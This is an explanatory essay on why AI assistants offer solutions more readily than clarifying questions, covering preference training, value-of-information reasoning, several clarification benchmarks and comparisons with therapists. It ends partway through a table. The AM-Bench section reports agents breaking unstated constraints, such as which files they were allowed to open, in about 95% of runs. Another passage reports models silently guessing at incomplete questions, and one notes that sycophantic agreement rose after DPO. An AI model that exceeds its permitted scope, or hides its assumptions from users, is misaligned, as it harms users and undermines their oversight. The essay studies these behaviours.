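# Why AI assistants offer solutions more readily than questions, and whether preference training is the cause

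## What is the complaint, and how are assistants trained?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. People use them for tasks like drafting an email or fixing a spreadsheet, and for problems they might otherwise take to a friend or a doctor. A common complaint is that assistants give advice or a finished answer when a good listener would first ask a question. One popular explanation is that this comes from a stage of training in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

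An assistant could reply to the message "I was passed over for promotion again and I can't sleep" in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem-solving reply | "Keep a fixed bedtime, leave your phone in another room, and ask your manager for written feedback." |
| Reflection of feeling | "You feel overlooked, and it is keeping you awake." |
| Follow-up question | "What did your manager tell you about the decision?" |
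| Clarifying question | "Do you mean that you can't sleep tonight, or that this has gone on for weeks?" |

A problem-solving reply offers advice, steps or a solution. In this case the message contains no request, so the adviser has to guess whether to address the insomnia or the career. A reflection restates what the person feels or has been through. Both categories come from research on counselling. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses them, among 13 techniques, to label what language models do when people set them up as therapists.

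Clarifying questions and follow-up questions are easy to confuse. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) define a clarifying question as one that asks what the person meant, and a follow-up question as one that asks for more once the meaning is understood. In a test they borrow from the linguists Benotti and Blackburn, a question that sounds awkward after "O.K." is probably a clarifying question. "O.K. What did your manager tell you?" sounds natural, but "O.K. Do you mean that you can't sleep tonight?" sounds odd. When Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 label transcripts without worked examples, it scored only 0.40 out of 1 at identifying clarifying questions. It scored 0.85 once they added examples to the prompt.

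Shaikh and colleagues group both questions with acknowledgements ("I see", "I understand") as grounding acts, which build shared understanding between speakers. They count a message as an acknowledgement only if it does nothing else, so the reflection in the table would probably not qualify. A reply may also mix kinds, for example by giving five tips and ending with a question. Chiu and colleagues let one reply carry several labels, whereas Shaikh and colleagues gave each message only one, so percentages from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

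### From text prediction to an assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads a very large body of text and learns only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, processed about 6 trillion tokens in the main part of this stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, stresses that a base model continues a text rather than answering it. Given the message about the promotion, it might write the next line of the complaint, or a stranger's response from a web forum. Pretraining favours advice over questions only to the extent that advice is more common in the text.

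Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this predictor into something that answers. Developers give the model requests paired with example replies and train it to reproduce the replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote replies to roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors had to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip any input where the task was very unclear. That rule is sensible for getting usable data, but it also removes many of the requests for which a clarifying question would have been the obvious reply. Newer models often imitate other models instead of people. The conversational version of Olmo 3 had about 2.2 million examples at this stage, some written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so it may have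 picked up habits that those models acquired in their own training.

Preference tuning comes next, and it is the stage that the complaint is about. Developers supply comparisons of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the kind judged better more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies by how much a contractor would prefer them. The assistant then wrote replies to further prompts, the reward model scored each one, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its SFT version. No user ever answers these replies, so a question's score doesn't reflect any answer it might have drawn.

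*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different way of comparing replies, used at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held whole conversations with a model, saw two candidate replies at every turn, and continued with the one they judged more helpful and honest. They knew the conversation so far, but they still rated each reply without seeing how the conversation would continue, which is what "single-turn judgement" means.

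Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting the assistant's change from a fixed reference model, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. The assistant writes no new replies during this training. The pairs don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs for Olmo 3 that were built by a fixed heuristic, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

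Many developers now combine human and machine judges. Reflection AI, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually detailed about this, collects new human ratings every two weeks and uses them to calibrate a judge model. In training, the judge compares each reply with a fixed alternative on nine attributes, including coverage, focus and how well the reply reflects an understanding of what the user wants. At this stage, Reflection keeps only the user's first message from each training conversation. The single-turn set-up of 2022 is therefore still in use, at least for training a model to be helpful in open-ended conversation.

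The last stage is verifiable-reward training. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests, and it gets credit when the check succeeds. A rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one published recipe of this kind, which uses school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program can verify were followed. No such program exists for replies to the message about the promotion. If this stage affects the reply, the effect must carry over from tasks where the model got credit for a final answer and would have got none for asking a question instead.

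The stages and their order vary. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and Bai and colleagues had no separate SFT stage of the usual kind.

### The argument from preference tuning

Chiu and colleagues found that the language models they tested offered more problem-solving than the average human therapist and, for most of the models, asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions. They called RLHF a "likely, plausible reason" for this. They argued that RLHF focuses on helping users solve their tasks and on giving advice, so a model may treat a client's distress as one more task. They also argued that RLHF rewards the helpfulness of the next reply, while therapy aims at changes that take many sessions, so a question that doesn't help immediately may be better in the long run. They added that the people who supply the comparisons for RLHF lack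 expertise in therapy.

Chiu and colleagues studied four finished models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) but did not compare any of them with its pre-RLHF version. Their explanation fits their results, but they did not test it.

They cite Bai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, but the two papers only partly support them. Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, and their prompts were mostly requests for tasks. In the reward model data, 45.6% were requests to generate text and 8.4% were chat. But their instructions to contractors for the final evaluations include, as an example of helpful behaviour, asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. The definition of helpfulness they built on, from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), also includes asking relevant follow-up questions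 when the AI needs more information. Bai and colleagues gave no fixed definition and largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. So the stated aim never ruled out questions. If preference tuning discourages them, it does so through what raters actually choose or through the short horizon.

Later researchers have taken up the part of the argument about the horizon. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained on single-turn rewards has no incentive to gather information when the benefit arrives only in later turns. Even raters who have no preference for advice and judge questions fairly as they appear on the page could undervalue them, because they never see the better answer that a question makes possible. The two parts of the argument also call for different remedies, since changing the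 criterion that raters apply would not by itself lengthen the horizon.

### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the pattern exists, that preference tuning causes it, that raters' habits are the reason, and that the pattern is harmful.

To show that assistants offer solutions more readily than questions, researchers have to count kinds of reply and compare the counts with some standard. The simplest count is the ask rate, the share of requests to which a model first responds with a question. It is most informative for underspecified requests, which lack information needed to answer them well. A raw rate can mislead, because an assistant that asked something every time would score high but be tiresome to use, so Shaikh and colleagues also check whether models ask at the same points in a conversation as people do. The result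 may also depend on when the tested models were released. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how much assistants support their users' control over their own affairs, 12 older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer the latest models, scored between 62% and 81%.

Testing whether preference tuning is the cause requires measuring the same model before and after it. Comparing two companies' finished products would not isolate the effect, because they differ in too many other ways. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 among these models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used Olmo 3's copies to measure a different habit, sycophantic agreement,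 the tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. The rate more than doubled after DPO, the preference-tuning stage, and stayed elevated through verifiable-reward training. It was lower when DPO used only the pairs judged by GPT than when it used only the pairs from the heuristic, so the data mattered as well as the method. SFT may also contribute to the shortage of questions. Shaikh and colleagues hypothesize that SFT and preference tuning together produce the shortage of grounding acts. A model that had learned from SFT examples to answer at once would already offer solutions more readily than questions before preference tuning.

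Even if preference tuning lowers the ask rate, that would not show that raters' habits are the reason. Showing this would require evidence that raters tend to pick advice over a good question in reply to the same message, and that changing the raters or their instructions changes the model's behavior. Raters also differ in their judgments. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. In some pipelines, raters' habits affect the training data only indirectly or hardly at all, as with the Olmo 3 pairs that came from a heuristic.

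A developer's decision can also make a model less likely to ask questions, as happened with Beam. Reflection had trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user holds back details and the model must ask for them, and Beam then began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection responded by adding two graders to the preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, including clarifying instead of answering. Preference tuning then made Beam ask fewer questions because Reflection wanted it to, although the company set the weight of each penalty by how well the grader agreed with human labels.

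Of the claims in this complaint, harm is the furthest from what most studies measure. Resemblance to poor therapy is a reason for concern, but Chiu and colleagues say their assessment does not include patient outcomes. To show harm, a study has to measure what people understand, decide or do after the reply, and compare them with people who were asked questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind with 180 participants and six everyday decisions. Clarifying questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, but those participants also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. Satisfaction alone would have suggested a clear benefit from asking that the participants' decisions did not show.

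## How often do assistants ask when a request is unclear?

A low ask rate is a fault only if the missing questions would have been worth asking. Suppose a request has three possible readings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer to the right reading is worth 1 to the user, any other answer is worth 0, and an extra turn subtracts c for the user's time and patience. An assistant that answers at once does best to pick the most likely reading, which gives an average value of 0.5. An assistant that first asks which reading the user meant can then answer correctly, which gives a value of 1 − c. Asking is therefore better if c is below 0.5. But if one reading has a probability of 0.95, answering at once gives an average value of 0.95, and asking is better only if c is below 0.05. The right ask rate is therefore between zero and one, and depends on the mix of requests.

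Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of this rule, which they trace to decision theory of the 1960s. Write V(b) for the expected value of the best available answer, given the assistant's beliefs b about what the user wants. A question q may draw different replies y, and each reply changes the beliefs to some b_y. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

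where the sum runs over the possible replies, and asking pays if this value exceeds c. The formula also covers questions that settle only part of the matter. In the example, the assistant might ask only whether the user meant the first reading. Half the time the user says yes, and the answer is then certain to be right. Otherwise the second and third readings remain, and the better guess is right with probability 0.6. The average is 0.8, so this question is worth 0.3, where a question that settled everything would be worth 0.5. Stakes matter too. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth 10 and a correct guess in an animal game worth 1. At a value of 10 every threshold in the example rises tenfold, and even an assistant that is 95% sure should ask if c is below 0.5.

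A question may draw no useful reply. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), models asked one question before a web search, and the simulated user had nothing to tell them in 60–70% of cases. Questions that asked only about a region or city failed even more often. If the question in the first example went unanswered two times in three, its value would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. Further questions also tend to be less useful than the first few. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent that turned requests into database queries was told to ask ten questions each time. On average, 4.8 of its questions concerned real ambiguities, 2.9 concerned things that did not matter, and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer.

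A user can also correct a wrong answer afterwards, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in the calculation. If a correction lowers the score by c, as a question does, then in the first example answering at once scores 1 half the time and 1 − c the other half. The average is 1 − 0.5c, which is higher than the 1 − c from asking first for any positive c. Asking first scores higher only if a correction lowers the score by more than twice as much as a question, as it would if the assistant had already sent the email. In a household-planning test without such corrections, the paper's assistant weighed asking against answering at each turn and met more of the user's preferences than an assistant that always asked.

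The argument from corrections holds only if the user notices the mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, participants who received no clarifying questions wrote follow-up requests in 54% of trials, but they named the error in only 38% of the replies that contained one. Answering first and waiting for a correction is therefore less safe than the arithmetic suggests, although participants who did receive questions named even fewer of the errors (30%).

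### VagueBench

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, used a benchmark called VagueBench to measure how often assistants ask clarifying questions. They took more than 100,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant and kept the 4,930 that already contained what an assistant would need for a good answer. Language models then labeled each query's intents (what the user wants done) and details (such as a budget or a format). The average query had 1.4 intents and 4.6 details.

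The researchers made two less clear versions of each query. The intent-vague version hides the task but keeps the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on its economic implications, becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The fully vague version also drops most of the details, leaving "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the annotated information and the second 19%.

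Zhang and colleagues know which details they removed from each request, so they can have another language model play the user. This simulated user has the complete request and reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it. It answers other questions with replies such as "you decide for me". In one case, the opening message is "Palo Alto Japanese food", and the hidden details are that the meal is a business dinner near University Avenue, at about $120 a head and preferably in a private room. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers the request, when nothing remains hidden, or after ten turns.

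Zhang and colleagues report the ask rate, the number of hidden items the model recovers per turn in conversations where it asks, and answer coverage. Answer coverage is an F1 score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the user's requirements that the final answer addresses with the share of the answer's contents that the user required, so both omissions and unfounded assumptions lower it. The test set has 250 queries in each version.

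| Model | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
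| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

None of the seven ordinary models asked questions in response to more than 11% of either kind of query, and larger models did not consistently ask more often. A system prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate to between 38% and 47%, so an inability to form questions does not explain the low rates.

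The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than a user might find them, because a reply that gives a substantive answer counts as an answer even if it ends with a question. A model that lists three restaurants and then asks about the budget is not counted as asking. Two graduate students judged that a question was warranted for 96–100% of a sample of the vague queries, but they could also see the complete query. Knowing that the user wanted a private room makes it easy to see that the assistant should have asked. The students' judgements don't measure how often a person who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" would ask before suggesting a restaurant. Still, an ask rate of a few percent is hard to justify for a message like "Help me work on this article".

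### What did not asking cost?

On intent-vague queries, coverage scores were surprisingly close given how much ask rates differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked less than 9% of the time and scored 0.60, while the model Zhang and colleagues trained to ask did so 88% of the time and scored 0.64. The gap in coverage was wider on fully vague queries, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.54 and the trained model scored 0.67.

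Asking does not explain all of that difference. The trained model also did better on complete queries, scoring 0.74 against 0.58 before training, though it asked questions on only 5% of them. This gain of 0.16 is about as large as its gain on intent-vague queries (0.15). Asking seems to have added much only on fully vague queries, where the model gained 0.29. On the rough assumption that the other improvements carry over unchanged, asking contributed about 0.13 of that gain.

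A strong model therefore loses little on this measure by not asking about an intent-vague query. Someone who sends an article and mentions five bullet points almost certainly wants a summary, so the most likely reading in the rule above has a high probability. Not asking lowers the score more on fully vague queries, but getting the missing information also takes more questions. These queries leave out about five items on average, and the trained model recovered 0.87 of an item per turn, so it would need five or six questions to learn everything. The coverage score does not subtract the user's effort in answering them. It also gives every item the same weight, whether it is a severe allergy or a preference for bullet points, so a small average loss could include a few serious omissions.

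The smaller open models guess worse, with coverage of only 0.35 to 0.38 on fully vague queries, so they have more to gain from asking. But they asked no more often than the other models.

Assistants ask much more often when a request gives them nothing to guess from. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing information, or occasionally declined to answer, on 31.7–35.9% of these questions, even though they were told only to answer accurately and concisely. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did so on 31.7% of these questions but asked on only 2.0–3.6% of the VagueBench queries. A list of restaurants is a passable reply to "Palo Alto Japanese food", but there is no sensible default for "this chief".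 The choice of test may also help explain why GPT-5 and two of its contemporaries scored much higher on HumanAgencyBench.

Even here the models answered about two thirds of the incomplete questions. They said whom or what they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 5.7% of those answers. Their wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges such as "I think" about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones (27% and 22%), so a user would have had little warning that the model was guessing.

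The study also allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy models lose by not asking. In 469 cases, a model attempted both the complete and incomplete versions of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 cases and only on the incomplete version in 20, a net loss of about 16 correct answers per hundred. A clarifying question would have recovered that loss if the user had supplied the missing name. This gain is well below the 0.5 in the worked example, partly because the models often got the complete question wrong too.

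### Questions in real conversations

VagueBench and the Geronimo test use requests that researchers deliberately damaged. To study ordinary use, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of conversation logs. WildChat and Bing Chat contain conversations between people and OpenAI's models, the latter through Microsoft's chat service. In MultiWOZ, both sides are human, with a crowdworker playing the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the grounding acts in each message, with an average F1 score of 0.75 against the researchers' own labels.

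Their summary reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in this comparison are the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. But users and assistants have different jobs, and some of what users clarify is confusion caused by the model's reply. A fairer comparison is with the human assistants in MultiWOZ, who also clarified in 2% of their turns.

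Although the human assistants and the language models asked at equal rates, the models may have had more need to ask. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 3% of their turns in MultiWOZ, compared with 18% with the models. The human assistants may have asked little because little was unclear, perhaps because their tasks were narrower. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the differences between the three sets make direct comparison difficult.

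The language models differed more from human assistants on two other measures. Users of the models asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, whereas users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. These figures fit the complaint about assistants better than the clarification rate does. They also suggest another way to handle an unclear request, which is to cover several readings in one long reply. This spares the user a question but leaves them to find the relevant part.

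Misunderstandings tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening turns addressed a failure, and after one such turn, the next did the same 30% of the time. Among people with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began as a second attempt at something from the previous half hour. An early question might have prevented some of this, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if the assistant asked good questions.

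Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded as the benchmark required on 96% of the messages labeled as needing no question, but on only 2% of the rest. I would not rely on the 2% figure, if only because of how the messages were labeled.

The researchers trained a model to forecast, from the opening message alone, how the user would continue, and kept the messages with the most confident correct forecasts. They did not judge whether each message was unclear. Only a clarifying question counts as a correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?", one of the messages they kept, although a short list of common causes might serve the user just as well.

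### Scoring questions by regret

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, penalize a model for asking needless questions as well as for failing to ask needed ones. Their benchmark, RegretBench, scores whole conversations much as the rule at the start of this section does. A model earns 1 if it ends up with the reading the simulated user had in mind and 0 otherwise. The benchmark then deducts from that score for every token the model writes and for faults such as asking questions that don't distinguish between the possible readings, or asking more questions once the matter is settled.

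Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses among the useful questions with the same costs. To allow for the fact that some requests gain more from a question than others, Ta and colleagues divide by the most that asking could have gained:

normalised regret = (planner's reward − model's reward) / (planner's reward − reward for answering at once)

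A score of 0 means the model matched the planner. A score of 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer, and a score above 1 means it would have done better not to ask. The table shows selected results on ambiguous factual questions, where the model could ask a cooperative simulated user at most five questions.

| Model | Questions per request | Correct reading | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
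| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 84% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 80% | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.00 | 39% | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74% | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and found the right interpretation in only 39% of cases. K2-Think V2 asked about four questions each time and found it in 74%, but its score is by far the worst. Its questions alone cannot explain that score, because Llama 4 Scout asked about half as many and used roughly a twentieth of the tokens, so K2-Think V2 must also have been extremely wordy. How bad over-asking looks here depends on how heavily Ta and colleagues penalize each token, and they note that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

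Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than one question per request on this test but asked on fewer than 4% of VagueBench queries, so how often a model appears to ask can depend heavily on the test. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible in the wording, such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", and no single answer to such a factual question fits every interpretation.

Qwen 3.5 Flash's questions also helped less when the user answered them poorly. Its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 0.96 when the simulated user became vague, and to 1.00 when the user contradicted himself. In product search, where several products might suit the same request, the three models tested had normalised regret between 0.99 and 2.01. With all costs counted, their questions were no better than an immediate recommendation.

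### Newer models

None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can ask the user a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the reply, so asking holds up less of the work. The behaviour OpenAI describes is close to the value-of-information rule, but the company doesn't report how often the model asks or how many of its questions are needless. More reasoning does not guarantee that a model will behave this way, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

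*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often somewhat earlier models ask questions during agent work, in which a model carries out a task with software tools. It tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, along with GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others that left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. Every model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool use. Averaged over the incomplete versions, the agents asked questions in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The models were the same in all four, so their training cannot explain this difference.

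The agents seldom asked about constraints, such as which files they were allowed to open. When the request left these out, they finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rules in about 95% of runs. Huang and colleagues also estimated that if every question the agents asked had brought them the complete instructions, success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3 when the constraints were missing.

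## How do replies to distress compare with those of therapists?

VagueBench lists the details missing from each request. No such list exists for the message about the lost promotion and the sleepless nights, and its writer may not want anything solved. For messages like this, researchers have instead compared models' replies with what therapists say to similar clients, and the result depends on which therapists they use for the comparison.

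### The BOLT study

Using a framework they call BOLT, Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-70b and Llama2-13b to act as professional therapists, with a prompt modelled on ones posted in mental-health forums on Reddit. They tested the models in two ways. In the first, they cut off the transcript of a real session after the client spoke, and the model wrote the therapist's next turn. The client was real, but a human therapist had already steered the conversation. In the second, the model steered a whole session of up to 20 turns with an artificial client, played by GPT-4 after it had read a transcript of the real client's session.

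A GPT model, given definitions and examples in its prompt, then labelled each therapist turn with whichever of 13 behaviours applied. Six are kinds of reflection, for instance on the client's emotions or strengths, and three are questions about experiences, perspectives or emotions. The others are problem-solving, planning, normalising (reassuring clients and telling them their feelings are understandable) and psychoeducation (teaching them about symptoms, coping or treatment).

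Chiu and colleagues compared the models with therapists in 259 sessions, mostly of Motivational Interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for change before giving any advice. Earlier researchers had judged 155 of the sessions high quality and 104 low quality. Chiu and colleagues ran their classifier on these sessions too, and took the midpoint between the two groups as the average therapist. They called a model's behaviour undesirable if it departed from that average in the direction of the low-quality sessions. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each behaviour.

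| Behaviour | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-70b | Llama2-13b | Average therapist | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 57.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| Planning | 57.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Questions about experiences | 29.8 | 29.9 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Questions about emotions | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
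| Reflections on emotions | 13.8 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Reflections on strengths | 39.1 | 32.1 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| Normalising | 45.5 | 36.9 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 23.2 |

All four models did more problem-solving than the average therapist, by between 8.5 percentage points for Llama2-13b and 31.9 for GPT-4. Even Llama2-13b did more than the therapists in the poor sessions. The results for questions were mixed. The two GPT models asked far fewer questions about experiences than the average therapist and almost none about emotions. But Llama2-70b asked about experiences slightly more often than the average therapist, and Llama2-13b asked about emotions exactly as often. All four models had gone through RLHF, so a model trained this way does not always ask less than therapists do.

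The models also reflected more than therapists did, so they don't seem to ignore feelings. When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 reflected those emotions in 27.4% of its turns, the same rate as therapists in the good sessions. It offered problem-solving in 37.1% of these turns, compared with 19.0% for the average therapist and 12.1% in the good sessions. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70b showed a similar excess of problem-solving, while Llama2-13b's excess was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 asked about the feeling in only 1.6% of these turns, compared with 9.6% for the average therapist.

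The models didn't usually open with a list of tips, either. In the sessions it led itself, GPT-4 first asked about an experience at turn 1.7 on average and first offered a solution at turn 5.4, compared with turn 8.3 for the average therapist. The complaint that assistants jump to advice therefore only partly fits these sessions.

### How far can the BOLT figures be trusted?

The models give more advice than therapists partly because they do more of everything in each turn. GPT-4's 13 rates add up to about 342%, or 3.4 behaviours per turn, compared with 2.1 for the average therapist. As a share of all labels, problem-solving makes up about 17% for GPT-4 and 12.5% for therapists, and Llama2-13b's share is practically the same as the therapists'. Clients still receive more advice per turn from the models. Measuring by share also makes the shortage of questions look worse, because questions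 of all three kinds account for 11% of GPT-4's labels and 29% of the therapists'.

The classifier made many mistakes, scoring 57.7% on macro-F1, an average across the 13 behaviours that falls with both missed and false labels. Random labelling scored 14.1%. Errors that affected models and therapists equally would mostly blur the differences between them, but errors that depended on style would be more serious, since a model's tidy paragraphs look unlike transcribed speech. GPT-4's 32-point excess probably holds despite these errors, especially as a separate program that only counts words also found more language about goals and problem-solving in the models' replies. Llama2-13b's 8.5-point excess is less certain.

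Chiu and colleagues say that the models often resemble low-quality therapy, but this describes the models' handling of solutions more accurately than their behaviour as a whole. Across all their comparisons of frequency, timing and response to the client, they classed 33.7% of GPT-4's results as desirable, 32.1% as undesirable and the rest as uncertain. Both Llama models also had more desirable results than undesirable ones, and only GPT-3.5 had more undesirable ones.

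The study's models date from 2023, and GPT-4's rates changed a great deal when the researchers reworded the prompt, so the table describes only those models under one prompt. Because no patients took part, "undesirable" means only that a behaviour was more common in sessions that experts had judged to be poor Motivational Interviewing.

### Which therapy should be the yardstick?

Motivational Interviewing sets an unusually strict standard for advice. Its practitioners try to avoid pushing clients towards change, and the coding system used to judge them reflects this. According to *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), the system labels solutions offered without clear support for the client's autonomy as "persuade". It uses a different label when the counsellor first asks permission or stresses that the choice is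 the client's, and a third for neutral information.

BOLT has no label for asking permission before giving advice. A Motivational Interviewing coach would see a large difference between "Keep a fixed bedtime" and a reply that asks "Would it help to talk about sleep habits, or is that not the main thing tonight?" before describing a fixed bedtime. BOLT could label both replies as problem-solving. Its figures therefore show how often the models offered solutions, but not whether they asked permission first.

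Other schools of therapy put more value on solutions. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that good practice may look different in Problem-Solving Therapy. In that therapy, the client learns to define a problem, think of possible solutions and try one out. Discussing solutions is central to the treatment, but the client is supposed to do much of the thinking. A model that produced six solutions unprompted might therefore do badly by this standard too, because it would be taking over the client's work.

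The conflict is sharper with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Psychoeducation was more common in the poor Motivational Interviewing sessions (9.9% of turns) than in the good ones (5.2%), so GPT-3.5's rate of 24.5% counted against the model. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) treats psychoeducation as a core component of CBT and reports its near absence from some models' sessions as a gap. The same explanation of how avoidance keeps fear going would therefore lower a model's standing in one study and raise it in the other.

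BOLT's main findings may still apply beyond its original comparison. Chiu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 212 transcripts that covered several kinds of therapy, including CBT, and got very similar results. The models therefore respond differently from therapists more generally, though this does not show whose responses are better. The objection that applies most widely across schools of therapy is about when solutions are offered. Even a problem-solving therapist has to find out what the problem is, and Chiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that solving a client's problem before empathising can harm the relationship. Measuring how often a model offers solutions does not distinguish a suggestion made after ten minutes of listening from one made after a single sentence.

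### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by giving therapists and chatbots the same messages. It uses two scenarios of five or six messages each. In the first, someone is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the second, someone describes depression and social anxiety, then begins to express suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists, with 3 to 49 years of practice, typed a reply to each message as if texting a client. The researchers also sent the messages to seven chatbots in May 2024.

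Two researchers labelled the replies using an inventory of techniques from many schools of therapy, so the replies weren't judged by the standards of just one. The counts are averages across the two scenarios.

| Behaviour | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
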